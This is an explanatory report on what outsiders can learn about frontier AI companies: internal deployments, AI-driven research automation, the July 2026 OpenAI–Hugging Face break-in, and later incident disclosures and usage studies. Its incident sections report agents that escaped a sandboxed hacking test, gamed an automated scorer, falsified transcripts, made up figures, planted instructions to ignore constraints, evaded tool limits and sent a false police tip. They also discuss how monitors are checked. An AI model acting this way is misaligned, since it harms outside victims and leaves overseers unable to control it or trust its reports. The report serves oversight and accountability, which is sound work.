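Both proposals would also need someone to enforce them. Companies retrain their models continually, so it may be unclear when a waiting period starts, and people could disagree about what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". An advantage of Patel's version is that release dates are public, but they don't show outsiders whether the company is already using a better model to build the next one.

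## Finding out how AI is used inside the companies that build it

When only a company's staff use a powerful model, there are no customer complaints or sales figures to reveal it, so outsiders rarely hear about it until the company or its employees speak up. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and had posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that this happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure. In the meantime, OpenAI celebrated the model's success in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

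Internal models can also be riskier than public ones. Researchers often test versions that lack the public product's guardrails, and one such version took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Models that help build their successors may work directly on training code and experiments. Transformer points out that such a model could falsify numbers or hide inconvenient results, and researchers who don't know the right answer in advance would struggle to notice. California receives confidential summaries of these risks, but only one science adviser reviews them.

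*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Companies have released more since then, and outsiders now need a way to judge what is still missing.

### Fifteen questions for a developer

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions under four heads.

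| Head | Questions | Why outsiders need the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to public ones? How do they score on benchmarks of AI research? What share of the computing power for running models internally do they use? Where are they stronger than public models? | To judge how risky the models are and how fast they are improving |
| Usage | What tasks do they do? How long do they work without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | To judge how far an error or sabotage could spread |
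| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour? | To judge whether the safeguards suit the risk |
| Governance | Which uses are off limits? What rules do staff follow? Which behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? How does it update its practices? Who has access? | To judge who controls the models and who would catch a problem |

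Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for tasks that shape its AI development or core systems, such as AI research, generating training data, testing models or maintaining infrastructure. Kwon and Casper instead count models that only the developer can use. The task-based definition excludes a model that only helps the sales team but includes a publicly sold model that also writes training code. This makes sense for oversight, because a flaw in training code matters just as much when the public can use the model that wrote it. However, the definition could miss an unreleased model used only for mathematics. Charnock and colleagues think unreleased models are very likely to do some of the listed tasks, but it is safer for a map to give them their own row.

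Companies might object that the answers would reveal trade secrets, such as a new training run or a new way of using AI in research. Charnock and colleagues reply that the public needs only a broad summary and that regulators and evaluators can receive the details in confidence. A company could also delay publishing how its internal models relate to its products.

A company that reveals it has moved a lot of computing power to automated research may also fuel a race, because its rivals may feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rounded or normalised figure or, if even that might feed a race, giving the exact figure only to regulators and evaluators. This is a sensible compromise, but a confidential figure leaves the public's column of the map empty.

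Anthropic made a similar distinction when it let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This argument is stronger for research methods than for safety practices, which rivals could copy without making AI development any faster.

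Charnock and colleagues concede that, even with confidentiality, a regulator may dislike what it reads, and a company that expects to disclose bad findings may avoid looking for them. A reader also can't confirm the answers without access to the company. They recommend that companies unwilling to answer all 15 questions start with four: where internal models are stronger than public ones, what safeguards are in place, what behaviour the company watches for and how it will respond, and how much of the training process human experts review.

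### What three companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. On 17 September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, and that AI at least collaborates on more than 90%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that this count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the full number could be higher.

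A monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reach a human.

Anthropic also disclosed what share of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in one week of July. The share was about 6% overall and 12% for research that AI carried out. Soni notes that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true shares may be higher. Scripps News and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, both wrongly reported that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring. The figures cover safety work in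 general, and only as a share of the computing power used for AI research.

According to Transformer, OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Transformer doesn't give the starting share. It must have been 1% or less, since no share can exceed 100%, but the final share could be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of OpenAI's computing power. In the same week as Anthropic's report, OpenAI also described six incidents in which models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as hiding mistakes or seeking credentials they weren't authorised to have.

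The main figure for Google is that AI generates 50% of its new code, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Google also took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents inside the four companies. METR may therefore know things about Google's internal use of AI that the public doesn't.

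The checklist below draws on Charnock and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, METR and press reports. A dash means that none of these sources records an answer, though the company may have given one. Google's column is the least certain because the sources cover Google much less.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to public models | – | Partly: one was GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails | – |
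| Benchmark scores | Partly: released models, and Mythos before release | Partly: released models | Partly: released models |
| Share of internal computing power | – | Partly: growth in internal coding only | – |
| Lead over public models | Partly: Mythos's hacking ability before release | Partly: described one unreleased model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol | – |
| Tasks | Answered: research and engineering | Answered: coding, debugging training runs | Partly: coding |
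| Time without human steering | Partly: share of work that Claude leads | – | – |
| Human review of training changes | – | – | – |
| Safeguards | Answered: checks before and after actions | Answered: monitoring of coding agents | – |
| Attempts to defeat safeguards | Partly: three-week test by a METR researcher | Partly: government tests of its filters | – |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Partly: released models | Partly: released models | Partly: released models |
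| Banned uses | – | – | – |
| Rules for staff | – | Partly: policy on raising concerns | – |
| Behaviours watched for, and responses | Partly: numbers blocked and escalated | Partly: escalation process, six incidents | – |
| Updates to practices | Partly: periodic risk reports | Partly: fixes after the GitHub incident | – |
| Who has access | – | – | – |

Entries marked "answered" are those where the company has given only a broad description, so they get the grade "stated" unless someone has checked them. Company summaries can mislead. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how fast progress was accelerating.

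The most useful missing figure is the share of training changes that a human expert reviews, which is one of the four priorities. It would show whether people still check the work that shapes the next model, and a single percentage would reveal little to a competitor. Anthropic's 50 escalated cases a week are not a substitute, because they are transcripts that looked suspicious, and a harmful change to training code might not look suspicious.

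### What it means for AI to "lead" research

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 90% of work at AL3 or above includes the 26% at AL4, so AI collaborates on roughly 64% without leading it. None of the work measured has reached AL5.

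The share that Claude leads was below 1% in February. Work counts as "led" only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. The sharp rise since February therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in six months.

The share can also rise without replacing any human work. Suppose staff complete 100 tasks a month, and Claude then takes on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26% of all tasks, but the staff do as much as before. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar objection to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, arguing that having AI changes which work a company takes on.

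Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint. Such records could give a distorted picture, because people may discuss a difficult experiment at length and hardly mention a routine one. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company warns of the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. If the method stays the same, the index is probably better for tracking changes at Anthropic over time than for establishing how much of its research AI leads.

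### Why more code doesn't mean equally faster research

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for code they would never have written themselves. Research therefore did not necessarily become five times as fast, even though people wrote only a fifth of the code. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code.

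Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the time it used to, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck.

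Measurements at Anthropic give very different impressions of how much AI has sped up its work:

| What was measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–24 | 8 times | Ignores the code's value and all other work |
| Staff estimates of their output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times | Relies on self-assessment |
| Informal staff polls on the best internal model, October 2026 | 12 times | Respondents put in little effort |
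| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, against earlier growth | 1.9 times | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

Anthropic, too, considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line of code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about code quality is also doubtful, since Anthropic found Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

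Staff estimates depend heavily on what staff are asked. In a METR (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. This makes Anthropic's fourfold figure hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company never made clear what it meant by productivity and published almost nothing about the survey. METR (2026) raised similar concerns about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its sample size and framing.

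The 1.9-fold figure is the best guide to Anthropic's overall pace because it measures results, but it doesn't isolate AI's contribution. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that estimate very uncertain. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, OpenAI's hundredfold rise is growth in a share of computing power, and Google's 50% is a share of new code. Google's and Anthropic's code figures aren't comparable either, because much of Google's code runs products such as Search and Maps, while Anthropic's business is AI. Google could automate its AI research more than Anthropic does and still report a lower figure for code. Anthropic has called on other companies to publish comparable measurements, but it acknowledges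 that no standard method exists.

### Better measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could start to track. Some measure how much AI research is done by AI. Others track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as research on capabilities, and whether people can still supervise the work. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap".

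Anthropic's monitoring figures are ambiguous. If a monitor blocks one action in 47,000, the agents may be behaving well, or the monitor may be missing most of the harmful actions. To find out, Chan and colleagues suggest instructing a model to sabotage research in a closed copy of the company's systems and recording how often the safeguards catch it. A high catch rate would make a low rate of blocked actions more reassuring. However, a copy is less realistic than the real systems, and the test can't show how often a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

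Another metric is the share of AI-written code and analysis that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people supervised it. If defects are much more common in lightly supervised work, the company has direct evidence that it needs more review. Collecting this data takes considerable effort, because somebody has to track each piece of work and check it again later. A list of actions that AI may take without human approval would be much easier to compile, and would also answer some of the open questions about autonomy and banned uses.

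Several other measures need only records that companies already keep. One is computing's share of research spending, which should rise as AI replaces paid researchers but would also rise if chips became more expensive. Another is the number of researchers, which might fall with automation, though a growing company can keep hiring while it automates much of the work its researchers used to do. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If spending shifts from salaries to computing while AI takes part in more major decisions, automation is a more likely explanation than chip prices.

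The most direct way to measure AI's effect is a controlled trial that compares people working with and without it, but these trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found that many more developers were declining to take part in its study because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused may be the developers AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

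Outside researchers can estimate headcounts and computing power use from public sources, but most of the other metrics require a company's cooperation. For sensitive figures, such as the number of times AI tried to subvert research, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements. If the evaluators can test the index against the underlying records, its 26% figure could move from "stated" to "checked".

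## Following one incident into the public record

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Both companies have published dated accounts, and outside researchers have examined part of the evidence, so a reader can trace almost day by day who knew what. This means finding out when each event happened, when somebody noticed it, when somebody understood it, and when they told anyone else, which can be months apart.

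OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only inside the company, could hack. The tests ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Many copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

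### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | Public | Hugging Face | Regulators and police | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Nothing | Nothing | No sign that they knew | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Nothing | Nothing | No sign that they knew | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking tests and let them continue |
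| 5–7 July | Nothing | Nothing | No sign that they knew | Security staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing | Detected the break-in and cut off access | No sign that they knew | Unaware of the break-in |
| 16–17 July | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face; source unknown | The attack in detail, but not the attacker | Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report | Read the news and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
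| 20 July | No change | Learned of the link to OpenAI | No sign that they knew the source | Realised that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models did it | OpenAI's preliminary findings | At least what the public knew | Still investigating |
| 28 July | The main model was never meant for release; agents had used accounts on four other services | Had completed its own post-mortem | At least what the public knew | Still investigating |
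| 26 August | The earlier warnings, a dated timeline and an outside assessment | The same, plus its own logs | Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI | Its own full records |

Different teams at OpenAI knew different things about the incident. On 27 June, its on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the takeover of the internal service did not know the board existed, as the company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. A map should therefore record which team at the developer knew something, and whether that team told anyone with the power to stop the test.

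Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but couldn't identify the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events. The company guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a downloadable model with none, but the models were running in another company's internal test. On 20 July, the entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), still named no developer. Anyone who copied that entry into a map would have needed to correct it the next day.

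The two companies found the link by comparing what each knew. On 19 July, OpenAI staff stopped the tests after an alert about the company's own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face told them it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

The documents sometimes disagree. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison reproduces a timeline, based on a talk OpenAI staff gave in August, that puts OpenAI's enquiry as a customer on 16 July. The technical report puts it on 17 July. Hugging Face also corrected its account of how long the attack lasted. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the whole campaign took about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. The later and more detailed document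 is usually the better guide, but the conflict is still worth noting.

The public knows least about the regulators. Hugging Face didn't name the agencies it had contacted, and by 23 July the White House's cyber office had not answered questions from The National (2026). In September OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. None of this shows when any agency first learned that OpenAI was responsible.

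### How long each fact took to come out

| Fact | Who knew, and since when | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An OpenAI team, late May | 5 August, at a security conference | About 70 days |
| OpenAI staff let the tests continue after an alert | OpenAI's on-call staff, 27 June | 26 August | 60 days |
| Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July | 3 days |
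| OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI, 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |

OpenAI quickly explained an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, but took much longer to disclose what only OpenAI knew. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but didn't mention that staff had seen related activity three times before the break-in. OpenAI did call its findings preliminary, and reconstructing what so many agents had done took time, but this is a weaker excuse for leaving out the June alert than for leaving out technical details.

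The first statement also called the stronger model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be able to use it. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This correction matters for mapping blind spots because it means outsiders could not expect to learn about the model by waiting for its release.

### What the outside assessors could check

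OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the best evidence on what the agents did, but it covers only part of the incident. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the researchers read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs.

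OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but after they raised questions about gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three researchers couldn't read all of that, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. Their main counts, about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, are therefore estimates.

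Even so, they changed the public account of why the attack happened. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to obtain the test's answers. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hiding the answers better would not, on its own, have addressed this motive.

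OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its findings. That is a reason to read its choice of emphasis with some care.

On a map, the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July gets the grade "checked", and most of the rest of OpenAI's account gets "stated". For example, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm it.

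Several facts are still missing from the public accounts:

- **The instructions OpenAI gave the agents.** OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this omission from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.
- **The reason staff let the tests continue on 27 June.** OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.
- **The name of an outside service where agents stored files and stolen credentials.** OpenAI calls it "Organization 1".
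- **The exact length of the transcripts.** OpenAI redacted some of these figures to protect its intellectual property.
- **What each company told regulators and police, and when.**

### If the agents had not hit anyone else

If the agents had reached the internet but not broken into another company, OpenAI would probably still have discovered a serious problem, because the alert on 19 July came from an attack on its own systems. The public might have learned about one of the software flaws involved, since OpenAI had reported it to the supplier on 6 July. But OpenAI had published nothing about the earlier warnings, and no customer or victim would have been asking questions.

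OpenAI could have chosen to disclose the incident anyway. On 20 July it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how another model had misbehaved during internal use. It chose not to publish a similar account when its agents took over an almost abandoned German wiki for software developers that spring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents made roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade.

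OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The episode became public because outside researchers found the posts, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day.

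If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had no edit history to find. The warnings from May, June and early July would most likely have stayed withheld, perhaps until OpenAI chose to describe them in a later safety report.

The public might also have learned less about other companies. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched its own transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted the search, but doesn't prove it.

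### Incidents that companies disclosed by choice

On 16 September, 12 days after the researchers exposed the wiki incident, OpenAI published reports on six more cases. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes most of them. In one, a model used an access key left exposed online, still couldn't find the figures it needed, and made them up. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into 27 of the summaries it used to continue its work. In the earliest case, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.

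OpenAI also set itself deadlines. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that OpenAI will publish incidents it considers ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a closer look within 12. Complicated cases, particularly those involving third parties, will take longer, though OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice. These deadlines improve on an 11-month wait, but OpenAI decides which one applies, and a case like Hugging Face would probably go through the slowest process.

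On 9 October, Anthropic published its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a form it shouldn't have, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on its web tool. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

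On the morning of Anthropic's report, Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipients of a false tip that Claude had sent about an unsolved murder, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

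| Incident | Who brought it to light | Time until the public knew which company was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic and the police | 83 days |
| Posts on the German wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Months |
| Claude's break-in during a hacking test, January 2026 | Anthropic | About 8 months |
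| Uploaded file, October 2025 | OpenAI | About 11 months |

The public found out fastest when the victim noticed the attack. Hugging Face was monitoring its systems closely and stopped the intruder within days. In Philadelphia, a spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached the unit that vets tips for detectives. Five cases can't establish a rule, especially since all five eventually became public, but they suggest that how soon the public finds out depends heavily on whether the victim is watching.

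### Did California receive a report?

The Hugging Face break-in could easily fall below California's threshold, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and there is no sign of any of these. The closest category covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the developer. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company called the incident a "warning shot", so a regulator could argue that it had reached that conclusion, but Fischer and Presta found that the incident did not clearly meet the threshold.

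No public evidence shows whether OpenAI filed a report. If the law applied and the 15-day clock started on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. OpenAI's statement of 21 July and its updates don't mention one. The public can't look it up either, since incident reports are confidential and the state's yearly summary may give only totals. A mapmaker should therefore grade the public's cell for whether a report exists as "none", and ask both OpenAI and the state.

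### Why one case can't show how often this happens

The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented because a capable victim noticed it, the developer admitted responsibility, and outside researchers saw some of the records, but it may not be typical. OpenAI said that its six September cases were not a full account and did not show how often its models misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled mostly from public documents, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

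Estimating a rate requires searching a known set of records and counting the incidents. Anthropic has come closest to doing this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three break-ins, or one for every 47,000 transcripts, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic therefore searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million.

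The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because most of the transcripts in the larger set came from other kinds of work. The smaller set is more useful for judging the risk of a hacking test, and the larger one for judging how often such break-ins occur across Anthropic's testing and training. Neither rate applies to OpenAI, which has published no comparable count. A map can therefore use the Hugging Face case to show how one break-in happened, but its entry for how often OpenAI's models break out of tests is still "none".

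## Finding out who uses released models and for what

After a company releases a model, many more people can test how it behaves, but nobody sees everything people do with it. The developer and other companies each log the requests that reach their own servers, and use of a downloaded model may leave no record outside the computer that runs it.

### Who holds the records

| How people reach the model | Who holds the record | What the developer can learn |
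|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The text and the account, but not always who is typing |
| The developer's programming interface (API) | The developer and its customer | The requests, but often not the customer's own users |
| A business account | The developer and its customer | Whatever the contract allows |
| A cloud company that resells the model | The reseller | Whatever the reseller passes on |
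| A downloaded copy | Whoever runs it | Nothing, unless that person reports it |

If a software firm builds a legal assistant on Claude, Anthropic sees requests from the firm and may not know whether a lawyer or a tenant typed them. Business contracts can also limit what an AI developer's staff may read or how long the developer may keep the text. OpenAI uses software to classify messages for its studies of business use, and says no employee looked at individual customers' data.

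The name on an account can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from companies they broke into, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the logs, this activity would at first have looked like it came from the company whose key was stolen.

The use of downloadable models is the hardest to track. Hosting sites count downloads, but one company may download a model once for 10,000 employees, while an automated test system may download the same files every night without anyone using them. People also alter models and share them under new names. Outsiders can survey organisations about the models they run, or scan the internet for servers that leave a model open to the public, but a careful user can avoid both. Even the victim of an attack may be unable to tell whether it came from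 a commercial model or a downloaded one, as Hugging Face found in July.

This gap matters most for misuse, because someone banned by one company can switch to a downloaded model. According to Anthropic, free attack software such as PentAGI now reproduces much of the automation that the company saw in a suspected state-sponsored hacking campaign in 2025. If someone runs that software with a downloaded model, no AI company has logs of how they used the model.

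### How companies study their own users

OpenAI has documented its method in detail. For the first release of its Signals data, it sampled 100,000 messages a month from adults' individual accounts and stripped out personal details. Language models, not researchers, then read each message and labelled its topic, whether it seemed to be part of a job, and whether the user wanted information, wanted a task done or was expressing a feeling.

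OpenAI then added random noise to the counts before turning them into percentages. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to learn anything about any one message from the published figures. OpenAI set the noise so that adding or removing one message could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance. It also grouped rare work activities under "Other".

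These steps protect users, but they also remove the rare uses that matter most for mapping risks. Suppose one message in a million asks for help with a weapon. A monthly sample of 100,000 messages would include no such requests about nine times out of ten. Yet if a billion people each sent ChatGPT one message a day, it would receive 1,000 such requests daily.

Classifiers also label requests without information about the user's purpose, so a fraudster who asks for a polite email to a supplier looks like an ordinary office worker. Companies have limited information about their users, too. OpenAI relies on self-reported ages and infers gender from first names.

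The published tables give shares of messages and rankings of countries, but no totals. A falling share can therefore hide growing use. If the total number of messages doubles while a topic's share drops from 10% to 7%, people are sending 40% more messages about it. Outsiders can download these tables but can't rerun the classification on the original messages, so the figures get the grade "stated".

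### The latest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about usage since the 2025 Stanford index, though mostly about products and not about particular models.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers accounts that people manage themselves. *How Organizations Use AI*, a working paper by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and administer. Anthropic (2026) reports on both personal and business use of Claude in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index.

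| Study | Period and sample | A main finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT individual accounts | July 2024 to September 2026; 100,000 messages a month in the first release | Making or analysing images and other media took up 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026 | Business and education accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Organisations that joined from January 2024 to March 2026; 1,764 of them, with 17.4 million messages, in the analysis of workers | Output grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026 | Personal accounts, the API and other plans |
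| Claude | Spring 2026; continuous sample, with no total in the main text | Personal use made up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends | API traffic through resellers |

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that its data covers only individual accounts and so understates total use at work and in education. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which draws on the same accounts, reports that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to carry out a task at work as outside work. It puts the number of users at more than a billion.

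The enterprise paper separates growth due to new customers from growth due to heavier use by existing ones. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, output grew about fourfold by March 2026, which accounts for roughly half of the total growth. The paper can't show how much AI a company uses overall, because its staff may also use personal accounts or products from OpenAI's rivals. For the part on public companies, Chatterji and colleagues used a random sample of customers to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. All five authors work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors.

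Enterprise figures can also go out of date within months. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced the overwhelming majority of enterprise output up to March 2026. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that by June, Codex produced 64% of the combined output. Both findings measure output in tokens, and agents like Codex write far more tokens per request than chatbots do, so Codex may still account for a minority of requests.

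Anthropic's main improvement in the June edition was to sample conversations continuously, whereas earlier editions each used a single week. The March edition, for example, drew on a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, as PPC Land reports. A week in February misses seasonal use, such as tax questions, which were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May.

Anthropic also classifies what people take away from each conversation. Explanations were most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. In November it added a study of 207,049 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results.

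OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for work use are not directly comparable. OpenAI sorts messages into work and non-work, so a student's essay normally counts as non-work. Anthropic sorts whole conversations into work, personal use and coursework.

### What threat reports show about misuse

Usage studies are a poor source of evidence on misuse, and some exclude it by design. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, left banned users out of its analysis of how people's habits change after they sign up.

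Companies report misuse separately, in threat reports. Anthropic released its latest on 10 September 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls it the company's most detailed account so far. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

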